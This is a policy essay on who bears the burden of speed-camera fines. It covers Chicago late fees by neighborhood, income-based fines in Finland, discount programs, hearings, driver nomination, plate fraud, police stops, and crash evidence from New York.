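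## Who pays more for the same ticket?

When a Chicago camera records a car going 11 mph or more over the limit, the owner owes $100, regardless of income. Some owners have much more trouble finding $100 than others, and the city charges more to those who do not pay on time.

ProPublica reported in 2022 that late penalties could raise a $100 Chicago ticket to $244 and a $35 ticket to $85. Both totals equal double the original fine plus 22%, which is probably a collection charge. If the owner still doesn't pay, the city can clamp or impound the car. ProPublica calculated that Chicago's Black neighborhoods had received more than half a billion dollars in camera penalties over 15 years, which contributed to thousands of impoundments, license suspensions and bankruptcies. Illinois has since stopped suspending licenses over ticket debt. The city has also made its payment plans easier to join, because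 filing for bankruptcy could cost a driver with large ticket debts less than getting on a plan.

Rodney Perry, the business owner who received 11 camera tickets in 2021, paid some of them, but the penalties eventually came to more than $700. He told ProPublica that he couldn't work out how to join a payment plan online. That November the city clamped his Jeep. Perry borrowed money from his sister to start a plan and free the car, paid further fees, and took an extra job at a restaurant. Someone with the same 11 tickets and a few hundred dollars more in the bank could have avoided all of this.

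### Late fees by neighborhood

To find out how common such cases are, Sutton and Tilahun analyzed 2,391,464 camera tickets that carried a fine and went to Chicago households from 2016 to 2019. The city's records gave the original fine, the amount paid and the amount still due, but did not list late fees separately, so the researchers counted anything above the original fine as a late fee. They matched each ticket to a census tract by the owner's address and took the tract's income from census surveys.

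Residents of the average tract paid 0.37% of their total income in camera fines and late fees over the four years, or about $211 per household. In some majority-Black tracts, residents paid as much as 1.5%. In nearly 140 tracts, about one in six, residents' share of citywide payments was more than 2.7 times their share of citywide income.

Those figures could be high simply because a tract received many tickets, as Black neighborhoods did. Sutton and Tilahun therefore also compared payments with tickets:

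relative ticket burden = tract's share of the city's payments ÷ tract's share of the city's tickets

A score of 1 means a tract paid the amount expected for its number of tickets. For fines alone, every income group scored about 1. For late fees alone, low-income tracts averaged 1.5, and some scored as high as 2.25.

In low-income tracts, 46% of tickets incurred late fees, compared with 17% in upper-income tracts. Low-income tracts received 23% of the city's tickets and upper-income tracts received 19%, so low-income tracts got about a fifth more tickets but more than three times as many late fees.

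Suppose owners in a low-income tract and owners in an upper-income tract each receive 100 tickets for $100, and the late fee doubles the fine. At the late-fee rates Sutton and Tilahun found, the low-income tract would owe $14,600 and the upper-income tract $11,700. Without the late fee, both would owe $10,000. The late fee produces the $2,900 gap because owners in low-income tracts miss the payment deadline more often. Differences in camera sites or driving cannot explain the gap, since both tracts receive the same number of tickets.

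This is a disparity under a rule that is the same for everyone, and nothing in the data suggests that the city treats owners differently by race or income when it adds the fee. But the size of the disparity depends on the size of the fee, which the city chose. With a $10 late fee, the same late payments would produce a difference of $290.

The score of 1.5 probably understates the problem because it counts only late fees that owners paid. Unpaid tickets were much more concentrated in low-income neighborhoods (40.7%) than in upper-income ones (7.14%).

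Sutton and Tilahun also found that the share of residents not working was the strongest predictor of late fees among the neighborhood features they tested. Tickets in majority-Black tracts were more likely to incur late fees even after the researchers controlled for that share and for income level. One possible reason is lower savings, which the model does not include. Savings may matter more than income when a bill is due within weeks.

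These figures are for tracts, and the researchers did not know the income of any ticketed owner. The gap between poor and rich owners is wider than 46% to 17% if the better-off residents of poor tracts drive more and pay on time. It is narrower if they are the ones who ignore their tickets, though that seems less likely. The $211 average also includes households that never got a ticket, so ticketed households paid more on average. The records also don't show whether an owner failed to pay on time because they had no money, forgot, or had moved and never saw the notice.

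### What a fine does to a household

*Fines and Financial Wellbeing* (Mello, 2024) links Florida's traffic citations from 2011 to 2015 to the drivers' credit reports, which can show what happens to a driver's other bills after a ticket. Mello also coauthored the Florida research on speeding discounts.

People who get tickets may differ from people who don't, so Mello compared drivers who had just received one with drivers who would receive one later. The analysis covers only speeding tickets, because a ticket for a broken taillight or lapsed insurance may be a sign that the driver is short of money.

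A speeding fine, which averaged $195, increased a driver's unpaid bills in collections by about $34. Unpaid traffic tickets are very unlikely to appear on a credit report, so this extra debt comes from other bills, such as medical and utility bills, which some drivers evidently left unpaid to cover the fine. Drivers with more than $200 of unused credit on their cards borrowed about $19 more on them and fell behind on only about $15 of bills. Drivers with less unused credit fell behind on $44 of bills.

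Three years after a ticket, the average driver's credit score was 2.6 points lower and their borrowing limit $330 lower. Mello also had payroll records from a group of large Florida employers that paid above-average wages. Over the same three years, the chance that a driver appeared in those records fell by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of 15%. Mello attributes this mainly to fewer people moving into good jobs, not to people losing work. Lower-income drivers accounted for the whole decline. Drivers who already had above-median earnings at one of these employers showed no change in their jobs or their bills.

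An average effect of $34 could mean that every driver fell slightly behind or that a few fell far behind. Mello estimated that at least 11% of drivers had to miss other payments to cover the cost of the ticket, or at least 38% under less cautious assumptions. That cost was about $315, including higher insurance premiums.

Chicago's camera tickets differ from Florida's speeding tickets, most of which come from officers. Florida suspends the license of a driver who doesn't pay within 30 days, and a ticket there can raise car insurance premiums. But drivers who paid their fines and avoided any premium increase had similar results, which suggests that the fine itself causes most of the harm. Mello did not study fines below $123, so a $100 ticket paid on time may do less harm. If the owner pays late, the ticket costs at least $200, about the average fine in Mello's data.

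### The case for a flat fine

Drivers can avoid a speeding fine by not speeding. Sutton and Tilahun have heard this objection in debates about camera tickets as "don't do the crime, if you can't do the time". It has some force, because Chicago already forgives slight speeding and a first violation, and a speeding car is equally dangerous to a pedestrian whatever its driver earns.

The danger of speeding justifies the fine better than it justifies the late fee, because missing a payment deadline endangers nobody. If two people drive past the same camera at the same speed, one can owe $100 and the other $200 because the second missed the deadline.

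A common argument against flat fines is that they deter rich drivers less. The legal scholar Dari-Mattiacci said in an Amsterdam Law School interview (2023) that wealthy people may not be bothered by a fixed fine and can in effect buy the right to speed. If so, a flat fine is also a poor safety measure. Sutton and Tilahun note that drivers from upper-income parts of Chicago got more than 500,000 camera tickets in four years, with little financial effect on their households. That total alone doesn't prove that the fines deter them less, because it includes drivers who got one ticket and then slowed down. A better test would be to charge rich drivers more and see whether they speed less.

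### Fines tied to income in Finland

Finland introduced income-based fines in 1921, partly to treat rich and poor offenders alike and partly because the government feared that inflation would erode fixed fines. Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, explains how the system applies to speeding. A driver going 7 to 20 km/h over the limit pays a fixed €140 to €200. Anyone going faster than that (20 km/h is about 12 mph) receives a number of "day-fines", usually 10 to 12 just past the cutoff and up to 120 for extreme speeds. One day-fine is worth:

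(net monthly income − €255) ÷ 60 − €3 for each dependent

The top quarter of earners take home about €4,060 a month on average. A driver on that income with no dependents owes about €630 for ten day-fines. The bottom quarter take home about €1,100, and the same calculation gives about €140, but the minimum for an income-based ticket is €200. There is no maximum, and in 2019 police fined the ice hockey player Rasmus Ristolainen €120,680.

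Kaila used only camera tickets, because officers choose whom to stop. The number of drivers at each speed changed smoothly across the cutoff of 20 km/h over the limit, even among high earners, for whom 1 km/h more could cost hundreds of euros. If drivers had known the rule and cared about the money, many would have stayed just below the cutoff. Kaila contrasts this with Germany, where another study found that drivers did stay just below the cutoffs in a fine schedule that was the same for everyone. Drivers who have never had an income-based ticket may not know what one would cost, in which case the amount cannot deter them.

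Kaila compared drivers caught just above the cutoff with drivers caught just below it, who had driven at nearly the same speed but paid about €200 less on average. Drivers with the larger fine were about 15% less likely to commit another traffic offense in the next six months, although the effect had faded by the end of a year. The drop came from high earners. In the top quarter by income, the fine jumped by about €500 at the cutoff and reoffending fell by 4.5 percentage points, while in the bottom quarter the fine jumped by about €50 and reoffending hardly changed.

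Rich drivers, then, do respond to a fine large enough for them to notice. But this does not quite show that a flat fine deters them less. Kaila also looked at small increases in the fixed fine, and drivers in every income group responded in much the same way, though the increases may have been too small to reveal a difference.

The strongest argument for the Finnish system is that an equally effective flat fine would make low-income drivers pay much more. Kaila estimated that a flat fine could prevent as much reoffending at the cutoff if it rose by €215 for everyone. Under the Finnish system, the increase is €52 for the poorest quarter of drivers and €499 for the richest quarter. With the flat fine, the poorest quarter's total fine would rise from about 25% of a month's net income to 40%.

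Raising a flat fine may not deter repeat speeding. *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (Gauriot and Wisniewska, 2026) compared drivers caught by fixed cameras just before and just after the Australian state of Queensland sharply increased its speeding fines in July 2022. Reoffending fell clearly among drivers who also received more penalty points, with no comparable drop where only the fine had gone up. Results from Florida are somewhat more favorable to larger fines, since Gonçalves and Mello estimated that ending officers' discounts would have cut reoffending slightly.

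How steeply fines should rise with income is a separate question. In *Income-Based Fines*, Payne and Kaila tested several justifications for the Finnish schedule, under which an offense that costs a low-income driver $250 can cost a rich one $100,000. One is that a fine should match the harm that speeding does to others, but they found that additional speeding does less harm as the driver's income rises, so this cannot justify charging the rich more. They also rejected the idea that speeding fines are a good way to redistribute money from people with high earning power.

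Payne and Kaila then surveyed people about flat and income-based fines. On average, respondents would have given up €144 million in government revenue to have fines depend on income. But they did not care much how steeply fines rose with income or how the policy changed the behavior of different income groups. Payne and Kaila concluded that fines should depend on income to some extent, though not as much as in Finland.

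### Discounts for people who apply

In Finland the police calculate each fine from the driver's income. Chicago and San Francisco have instead kept a standard fine and let people with low incomes apply for a lower one.

The City of Chicago (2022) opened enrollment for its Clear Path Relief pilot program on April 1, 2022. Low-income vehicle owners could clear debt from the previous three years by paying only the original fines. New tickets would cost them half the usual fine, with no late fees through the end of 2023. For those who enrolled, the program removed the late fees that made tickets cost more in low-income tracts.

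Applicants to Clear Path Relief had to confirm their income and keep documents to prove it. An earlier debt-relief program in Chicago enrolled 11,400 of the 500,000 people eligible, or about 2%, according to ProPublica, though the city's comptroller, Reshma Soni, called it a success. If Clear Path Relief did no better, and the people who enrolled were typical, the share of tickets with late fees in low-income tracts would fall only from 46% to about 45%.

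A later program, under Mayor Brandon Johnson, waived penalties and late fees on old tickets, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Chicago launches traffic ticket debt relief program*. Programs like this help people who already have debts, but the late-fee rule keeps creating new ones. Sutton and Tilahun recommended that the city stop doubling fines for late payment, cap late fees and set a time limit on collecting old tickets, and people would benefit from those changes without having to apply.

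California also reduced the standard fines. Assembly Bill 645, a 2023 law, lets six cities test speed cameras until January 2032, and a later law added Malibu. *Speed Safety Camera Program One Year Review* (Leng and Hornbostel, 2026), a presentation about San Francisco's program, lists the fines. The table compares them with Chicago's, leaving out collection charges.

| Speed over the limit | Chicago | Chicago, paid late | California pilot |
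|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mph | $35 | $70 | No ticket |
| 12 mph | $100 | $200 | $50 |
| 20 mph | $100 | $200 | $100 |
| 30 mph | $100 | $200 | $200 |

California fines a driver $500 for going over 100 mph but only warns a driver whose first violation is 11 to 15 mph over the limit. Fines rise more steadily with the danger of the offense in California than in Chicago, where a driver who pays late can owe as much for going 12 mph over the limit as a Californian owes for going 30 mph over.

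San Francisco also gives discounts to people who have low incomes or receive public assistance, according to the city's *Mayor Lurie launches first-in-state traffic safety program*. Hoodline (2025), a local news site, put the discount at 50% and the income limit at $30,120 a year for a person living alone. It also reported that critics call the discount a loophole that undermines equal justice. Whether it does depends on whether equal justice means charging everyone the same amount or imposing a similar burden on everyone. A flat $50 fine is a greater burden on people with less money, and a discount reduces that difference.

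Speeding has dropped sharply at San Francisco's camera sites since the cameras were installed, despite the worry that lower fines might not slow drivers down. The share of drivers going at least 10 mph over the limit fell from 11% before the cameras to 2% a year after launch, according to *One Year in, Speeding is Down by 79%* (2026), from the city's transportation agency, SFMTA. After 18 months the drop had reached 84%, according to Lindsey's *18 months in, San Francisco’s speed camera pilot proves effective* (2026), written for Walk San Francisco, a group that campaigned for the cameras. About two-thirds of the owners who received a warning or ticket never received another.

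Oakland began issuing speed camera tickets in March 2026. The City of Oakland's *Oakland Speed Safety Cameras* (2026) reports that by that summer, the number of vehicles going at least 11 mph over the limit had fallen by an average of 70% across the city's 18 sites. About half of the ticketed vehicles had not received a second ticket. Mayor Barbara Lee has said that the city offers sliding-scale fines and community service, according to the City of Oakland's *Oakland speed cameras significantly slow drivers down, report finds*.

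Other cities have been slower. No pilot city in Los Angeles County had a system running by October 2025, according to Streetsblog California's *Speed Camera Programs Working in San Francisco, Floundering in Bureaucracy in L.A* (2025). SFMTA reported in May 2026 that San Jose, Los Angeles and several other cities were still developing their programs.

San Francisco and Oakland measured speeds before and after at the camera sites, so their results could include changes that would have happened anyway. Speeding also fell at several Oakland sites after the city announced the locations but before it installed any cameras. Still, drops of 70% to 84% are large, and they happened where the lowest fine is half of what Chicago charges for the same speed. High fines do not seem necessary for cameras to reduce speeding, at least at the camera sites.

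Neither city's results are broken down by income, so it is impossible to tell from them whether drivers who qualify for discounts slow down as much as others, or how many of them apply. Early payment figures from San Francisco suggest that lower fines don't guarantee prompt payment. By October 2025 the city had collected a little over $600,000 of the more than $1.2 million it had charged, according to ABC7 News' *How much revenue was made after 16K citations in 1 month*, although some tickets were probably not yet due.

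AB 645 requires the pilot cities to evaluate the cameras' economic impact on the communities where they are used, according to a 2026 resolution before the San Francisco Board of Supervisors. The most useful evidence would come from comparing owners just below the income limit for a discount with owners just above it. If those who paid half price were no more likely to speed again, and more likely to pay on time, the discount would have made the penalty fairer without reducing safety.

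## Who gets out of a ticket?

Some owners pay nothing because they win a hearing, name another driver, qualify for an exemption or drive a car whose plate the camera can't read. The leniency that police officers used to show at the roadside could reappear in these ways of avoiding a fine.

### Hearings

Few owners contest camera tickets, and far fewer win. New York City issued about 5.9 million speed-camera tickets in 2023, and owners requested hearings on 2.8% of them, according to the city transportation department's *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program* (2024). Judges decided 138,970 cases that year, finding the owner not guilty in 14% and reducing the fine in another 7%.

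About 0.3% of New York's tickets ended in a not-guilty ruling. Chicago's share was about the same in 2019, when 1,443 tickets were overturned out of roughly 467,000 that carried a fine.

Hearings overturn too few tickets to explain much of the disparity in who ends up with a camera fine. If two groups each received 1,000 tickets and only the first group won any appeals, that group would still owe fines on 994 tickets and the second on 1,000. That 0.6% gap is much smaller than the 17% gap that Xu and colleagues found between Black drivers and others on the same Chicago roads.

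Hearings could still be unfair, because owners with good defenses may never ask for one. A 2014 audit of 15,885 Chicago red-light tickets found 126 invalid, or 0.8%, according to Chicagoist's *Audit Upholds Majority Of Red-Light Camera Tickets* (2014). If the city's speed tickets had the same error rate in 2019, more than half of the invalid ones were not dismissed. The comparison is rough because the cameras and years differ. The audit led to refunds for all 126 owners, whereas hearings help only owners who ask for one.

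Rochester, New York, shows the same difference. News10NBC's *Discrepancies in photos and late notices lead to dismissals* reports that the state's work-zone cameras caught 25,000 drivers in 24 days on one highway, and that the local court dismissed several of the first tickets to reach it because of discrepancies in photographs and late notices. If other tickets had the same faults, owners who had already paid gained nothing from those rulings.

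Researchers have published very little on who contests camera tickets and who wins. The New York report gives no results by race, income, neighborhood or legal help. Differences seem likely, because owners who lose wages by attending a hearing have less reason to contest a $50 ticket, and hiring a lawyer would usually cost more than paying it. Online hearings might reduce the lost wages. Chicago offers them over Webex, according to the City of Chicago's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but owners need equipment that meets the system's requirements.

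The format of a hearing may also affect the result. In *Judging at a Distance*, Hemrajani and Hobert (2026) studied traffic cases in three courthouses in Pulaski County, Arkansas, in 2020, when many hearings moved online because of the pandemic. Judges were less likely to dismiss charges in video hearings, though the disadvantage shrank when everyone used the same technology. The study was not specific to camera tickets, and an owner disputing a photograph may depend less on making a good impression than a driver disputing an officer's account.

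In the 2025 fiscal year, New York City judges dismissed 15,693 speed-camera tickets after hearings, according to the New York City Department of Finance's *Annual Report of New York City Parking Tickets and Camera Violations* (2025). Nearly half (7,455) were dismissed through the city's website, 3,634 in person, 3,202 by mail and 1,402 through a mobile app. These counts don't show whether the hearing format affects the chance of dismissal, because more people may have used the website. To compare the formats, researchers would need the number of speed-camera hearings of each kind and some way to allow for differences between the cases.

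Paper tickets are much easier to beat. Dismissals that year equaled 9% of the tickets New York issued for failing to display a parking-meter receipt, compared with 0.3% of speed-camera tickets. A driver who has the receipt can show it, but a car's owner usually has nothing that contradicts a radar reading.

The result may also depend on who hears the case. Robert Sussman, a Chicago hearing officer, said in 2014 that he threw out 60 to 70% of the red-light tickets contested before him, partly because he had seen evidence that yellow lights were too short. For speed cameras in 2019, the number of tickets overturned was only about 9% of hearings requested. Unless other hearing officers dismissed red-light tickets at a rate similar to Sussman's, an owner's chances depended heavily on which officer heard the case.

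Cities could find out who gets out of tickets by assembling one file of all tickets, including uncontested ones. The file would list each ticket's camera, recorded speed, owner's census tract, whether the owner asked for a hearing and in what format, whether a lawyer took part, the defense, the hearing officer and the outcome. Researchers could then compare owners whose cars the same camera recorded at the same speed. If the city assigned hearing officers more or less at random, they could also compare strict and lenient officers, as Goncalves and Mello did with Florida's highway patrol.

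### Who has to prove who was driving?

An officer who stops a car can testify about who was driving, but a camera that photographs only the back of the car doesn't show the driver. A city that uses such cameras must either hold the owner liable no matter who was driving or find a way to establish that the owner was the driver.

St. Louis tried the second approach. Under a 2005 ordinance, once the city proved that a car had run a red light and that the defendant owned it, the court would presume that the owner had been driving. An owner could rebut the presumption by affidavit or testimony. Sarah Tupper and Sandra Thurmond, who had each received two $100 tickets, sued the city in November 2013. The city dropped its cases against them two days later, but they continued the lawsuit. Both admitted that their cars had run the lights.

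In August 2015 the Missouri Supreme Court struck down St. Louis's red-light camera ordinance by six votes to one, according to KRCU's *Missouri Supreme Court strikes down red-light cameras in St. Louis* (2015). In its opinion, reprinted in the state transportation department's *Automated Enforcement Survey* (2018), the court distinguished the burden of production, which requires a defendant only to offer some evidence, from the burden of persuasion, which requires a defendant to convince the judge. St. Louis would drop a case only if the owner supplied "satisfactory evidence", so the court concluded that owners had to prove they weren't driving. In a criminal case the prosecution must prove every element of the offense beyond a reasonable doubt, which here included who was driving.

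Missouri courts treat prosecutions under city ordinances as civil proceedings with some criminal features, so a red-light ticket was not strictly a criminal case. The judges still applied the criminal rule, partly because of the size of the penalty. They wrote that many people would not consider $100 a small fine, and running a red light also put two points on the owner's license. In a 1973 parking case, the same court had considered it relevant that the fine was small and did not affect the owner's license or insurance.

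By that reasoning, a city with mild penalties has a stronger case for holding owners liable. New York charges owners $50 regardless of who was driving and adds no points to their licenses. Missouri cities could not leave out the points. On the same day, the court ruled that St. Peters had broken state law by not assessing them for red-light violations, according to KBIA's *Missouri Supreme Court Rules on Traffic-Camera Challenges* (2015).

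The judges noted that a city could avoid the problem by photographing the driver and using the picture as proof. That would protect owners who had lent out their cars, but reviewers would again see drivers' faces. The New York State Legislature instead required the city to keep drivers and passengers out of the pictures as far as practicable. Keeping drivers anonymous means the city sometimes fines the wrong person.

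Tupper and Thurmond had to pay for their own lawyers, which few people would do over a $100 ticket. But their lawsuit got every other owner in the city out of future tickets under the ordinance. When the state surveyed police agencies in the winter of 2017–18, Hannibal was the only city among 258 responses that reported still using traffic cameras.

### Naming another driver

In Chicago, a car's owner can't escape a ticket by showing that somebody else was driving. Many other places allow driver nomination, a formal statement by the owner that transfers the penalty to the driver. This is fairer to owners who lend their cars, but it also lets owners lie about who was driving.

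Gauriot and Wisniewska also used Queensland's 2022 rise in speeding fines to study nominations, in which a vehicle's owner names someone else as the driver. The owner has 28 days to do this, and the person named must have a valid Australian license. Making a false nomination is a crime, but the temptation can be strong because a driver who collects 12 penalty points in three years may lose their license.

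The change took effect on July 1, 2022. Fines rose at every speed, but points rose only for drivers going 11 to 12 km/h (about 7 mph) over the limit.

| Speed over the limit | Fine before | Fine after | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 km/h | A$183 | A$287 | 1 | 1 |
| 11–12 km/h | A$183 | A$431 | 1 | 3 |
| 13–20 km/h | A$275 | A$431 | 3 | 3 |

Gauriot and Wisniewska compared tickets from the 150 days before the change with tickets from the 150 days after it. Their model estimates the chance that an owner nominated someone else:

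chance of nomination = α + β × after + γ₁ × day + γ₂ × (day × after) + controls

"Day" counts the days from July 1, and "after" is 1 for tickets from after the change and 0 for earlier ones. The two γ terms allow for a gradual trend on each side of the date, so β measures only a sudden jump. If nothing else relevant changed that day, the new penalties caused the jump. The study also tracked nominations in 30-day periods to see whether any effect grew or faded.

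The researchers expected a bigger response at mobile cameras, which may photograph the back of the car, than at fixed cameras, which photograph the front and usually show the driver. Before the change, owners nominated someone else for about 1.6% of mobile-camera tickets. Afterward, the nomination rate for drivers going 11 to 12 km/h over the limit rose by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, a relative increase of roughly 30 to 60%. Nominations did not clearly rise at other speeds, where only the fine had gone up, or at fixed cameras.

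The evidence for a sudden jump is weak. The jump was not statistically significant in the main model (p = 0.112), though it was in some versions that used a longer or shorter period. A comparison with drivers going 9 to 10 km/h over the limit, whose points had not changed, gives better support. The difference between the groups became significant in September and persisted, which would make sense if owners learned about the new points gradually.

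The records don't show which nominations were false. Some owners may previously have accepted one point for a son or daughter, then started naming the real driver when the penalty rose to three. Honest nominations should have increased at fixed cameras too, so the lack of a clear rise there suggests that some of the new ones were lies. But the fixed-camera estimate for the same speeds was an increase of 0.4 percentage points, plus or minus about 0.8, which is compatible with no change and with a rise as large as the one at mobile cameras.

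The study has no data on drivers' race or personal income, so it can't show which groups benefit from nomination. Gauriot and Wisniewska did look at the typical income in the area of each offense. The rise at mobile cameras was statistically significant only in lower-income areas, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that richer areas differed. Drivers may also live far from the camera that catches them, the same problem that undermines the Washington figures on tickets per resident.

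The study suggests that who bears the penalty depends partly on whether the driver can be identified. To pass on points, an owner needs a licensed friend or relative who is willing to take them, and people who live alone or know few drivers may have nobody to ask. Gauriot and Wisniewska point out that Finland's income-based fines may also give high earners an incentive to transfer their tickets to people with lower incomes, though they have no evidence that this happens.

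### Exemptions, favors and hidden plates

Some drivers avoid camera tickets because the rules exempt them. Under the City of Chicago's *Red Light Camera Violation Defenses*, an owner is not liable if the vehicle was an authorized emergency vehicle or was lawfully taking part in a funeral procession. These exemptions are public, so people can debate whether they are justified. An officer who recognizes a colleague's car and lets it go grants a similar benefit without leaving a record.

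In ticket-fixing, an officer or clerk makes a ticket disappear as a favor after someone has written it. Cameras make this harder because the system records the violation before any officer knows whose car it is. A reviewer could still reject the photographs of a friend's car, and this would be hard to notice because reviewers reject many events for good reasons. Cities could look for such favors by having a second person check a random sample of rejections.

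New York City lets companies that make deliveries, pick-ups or service calls give up their right to hearings on parking and camera violations in exchange for lower fines. In the 2025 fiscal year, the program reduced $67.9 million in fines by $14.9 million, or 22%, according to the city's Department of Finance. The city bases the discount on how companies do when they contest tickets, and it charges the full fine for 21 safety-related violations. An ordinary owner has to contest each ticket to have any chance of a reduction. The program's rules are public, unlike an officer's favor, but they still give commercial fleets an advantage.

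Hiding a license plate gets drivers out of far more tickets than contesting them at a hearing. According to NYC DOT, reviewers rejected 45% of speed-camera events in 2023, up from about 10% when the program began. Reviewers attributed 65% of the rejections to plate fraud, which includes covered, defaced, fake and missing plates. That is more than 3 million events a year, over 150 times the number of tickets owners beat at hearings in 2023. Some of those events may not have been violations.

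Nobody knows the race or income of these drivers, because the city can't identify them. State legislators increased the penalties for plate fraud in 2024, and the city's transportation department has suggested sharing photographs with toll agencies to help trace the cars. For now, catching a driver with a fake plate often requires an officer to notice the car and decide to stop it.

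## Do cameras reduce police stops, and whom do they make safer?

Chicago's cameras ticket passing drivers fairly evenly, but officers can still make biased stops elsewhere. Cameras reduce the overall disparity in enforcement only if they lead police to make fewer of those stops. Otherwise, drivers get camera tickets in addition to the stops.

Suppose half the drivers on a road are Black, and police stop 70 Black drivers and 30 others. A camera on the same road issues 100 tickets, 54 of them to Black drivers, roughly as Xu and colleagues found in Chicago.

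| Enforcement on the road | Black drivers | Other drivers | Black share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 police stops | 70 | 30 | 70% | 40 |
| 100 police stops and 100 camera tickets | 124 | 76 | 62% | 48 |
| 50 police stops and 100 camera tickets | 89 | 61 | 59% | 28 |

Adding the camera makes enforcement look fairer by lowering the Black share from 70% to 62%, but police still stop the same 70 Black drivers, and the difference between the groups grows. That difference shrinks only in the last row, where police make half as many stops.

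### Chicago's stops

Recorded traffic stops in Chicago rose from fewer than 200,000 in 2016 to more than 570,000 in 2023, according to Levinson. The Chicago Police Department (2025) gives a lower total for 2023, 535,166. By either count, stops more than doubled while the city operated hundreds of cameras.

The usual explanation for the rise in Chicago's traffic stops is that they replaced stop-and-frisk, the police practice of stopping and searching pedestrians. Police cut back sharply on stop-and-frisk after a 2015 agreement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and traffic stops then surged. The ACLU calls them the "new stop-and-frisk". In a lawsuit, the ACLU of Illinois alleges that officers use minor violations as an excuse to look for evidence of crime, and that they disproportionately target Black and Latino drivers. If the allegation is true, these officers have no reason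 to make fewer stops when cameras catch speeders.

Stops might have risen even more without cameras, so the rise does not prove that cameras had no effect. Stops also multiplied in years when the number of cameras hardly grew, which makes the rise a poor test of their effect. Chicago installed most of its speed cameras in 2013 and 2014, and the number of red-light cameras fell from nearly 400 in 2013 to about 300 by 2020.

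So few of Chicago's police stops are for speeding that cameras could have replaced all of them without visibly changing the total. Speeding stops might be rare partly because cameras had already replaced some of them. Researchers could test this by comparing speeding stops in police beats that got cameras in 2013 and 2014 with those in beats that did not. Such studies are hard to find because researchers studying cameras have mostly counted crashes and tickets.

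Such a study would also need better records than Chicago keeps. Officers documented 45% fewer stops in 2024 than in 2023, according to Impact for Equity's *Chicago Police Department 2024 Traffic Stops Data Report* (2025), but dispatchers recorded 504,665 stops in 2024 while officers documented only 293,139. In 2025 officers documented 224,846 stops and left out about 267,000, according to WTTW News' *CPD Failed to Document 267K Traffic Stops in 2025*. Together these make about 492,000 stops, less than 3% below the dispatchers' 2024 count. Chicago added 50 speed cameras in 2025, and anyone who relied on the documented stops would conclude that stops fell by almost a quarter that year.

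Levinson suggests automating enforcement of the plate, registration and equipment violations that lead to many of Chicago's stops. But a camera would have to check the plate of every passing car, which raises worries about surveillance. Officers in some places have used plate readers to stalk people, according to a 2026 article in Vital City, a New York policy journal. The article recommends deleting traffic data often and keeping it separate from other law enforcement databases.

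### Cities that limited minor stops

A city can also tell officers to stop fewer drivers. Philadelphia's Driving Equality Law has barred police since March 2022 from stopping a car solely for any of eight minor violations, such as a damaged bumper or a single broken light. Stops associated with those violations fell by 54%, or nearly 16,000, between 2021 and 2022, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphia’s driving equality law reduced traffic stops but not racial disparities* (2023).

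The disparity remained because stops of white drivers fell faster. WHYY's *Data shows Philly traffic stops involving Black men are down 54%* reports a decline of 54% for Black drivers and 64% for white drivers. If police had stopped 300 Black drivers for every 100 white drivers before the decline, they would now stop 138 and 36. The ratio would rise from 3 to 3.8, while the difference would fall from 200 stops to 102. After three years, the law's sponsor said it had fallen short of its goal, according to KYW Newsradio's *Philadelphia prohibited police stops for minor traffic offenses to fight racial disparity*. The law did fall short when measured by the ratio, but many Black drivers avoided a stop.

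*The Impacts of Philadelphia Traffic Enforcement Reform on Traffic Stops* (Ross, 2025), a student thesis, used police records from 2021 to 2024 to compare Black and Latino drivers with everyone else. Stops of Black and Latino drivers did not fall significantly relative to stops of other drivers, but frisks and searches did. The method assumes the law barely affected other drivers. If the law also prevented many stops of white drivers, the comparison would miss any reduction the two groups shared.

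Philadelphia also shows how easily cameras could be wrongly credited with a drop in police stops. The city began using speed cameras in January 2020, and from May average monthly police stops fell from about 27,000 to about 10,000, according to *Traffic Safety Impacts of Reduced Police–motorist Interactions* (Chaudhary, Tison and Solomon, 2026). The pandemic began between those dates, and the Driving Equality Law came almost two years later.

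The result was clearer in St. Paul, Minnesota, where the county attorney's office also said it would not prosecute most felonies that came out of minor stops. This removed much of an officer's reason for making them. Stops on a minor pretext fell from an average of 487 a month to 49, with no significant change in crashes. *S.F. police stopping drivers for minor violations far less after policy change* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026) reports that San Francisco police have made far fewer minor stops since a policy change and have used less force in traffic stops, without a rise in crime. San Francisco has also installed speed cameras, but their effect on stops can't be separated from that of the policy change.

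Fewer stops might mean more crashes. Chaudhary and colleagues studied six cities, and results differed among the three where stops fell most steeply. Fatal and serious crashes were 15% higher than expected from earlier trends in Minneapolis and 22% higher in Philadelphia, but Nashville, where recorded stops fell by 88%, had no significant increase. The study had no comparison cities, and the declines in stops in Minneapolis and Philadelphia both began in May 2020, when the pandemic was changing how people drove. The Nashville data end before the pandemic.

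Stops for dangerous driving may still save lives. From 2013 to 2016, police in Fayetteville, North Carolina, raised the share of stops made for safety violations from 30% to more than 80%. Traffic deaths fell by 28% relative to a comparison group, although the police also made more stops in total. A city that wants fewer stops therefore needs another way to discourage speeding, and cameras are the obvious candidate if they prevent crashes.

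### Crashes in New York and Chicago

The best recent evidence that cameras make streets safer comes from New York City, which switched on its speed cameras at different times between 2014 and 2023. *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck, 2025) uses these different start dates in a difference-in-differences design, which works like Goncalves and Mello's comparison of strict and lenient officers. It takes the change in crashes near a new camera and subtracts the change over the same months in places without one. This removes citywide influences such as the pandemic, as long as the two sets of places would otherwise have followed the same trend.

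The data covered about 700,000 collisions, 200,000 injuries and 18 million tickets. Cameras reduced collisions by an average of 5% a month and injuries by 2.5%. Over the first seven months, the researchers estimated cumulative declines of 30% in collisions and 16% in injuries.

The larger figures match the monthly ones compounded over seven months (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). If they were calculated this way, they show how far the monthly count had fallen by the seventh month. The share of collisions avoided over the whole period would be smaller, about 18%.

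These effects apply within 900 feet of the camera intersections, according to Rutgers University's *Automated Speed Cameras Improved Road Safety in NYC* (2025). Speeding violations dropped sharply from the second month, and the effects on crashes were largest in Manhattan and Brooklyn and where traffic was heavy. A separate study described in NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior* also found that the effect varied by neighborhood. New York allows speed cameras only in school zones, so the results may not apply to other kinds of road. The collision data also come from police reports, which miss some crashes.

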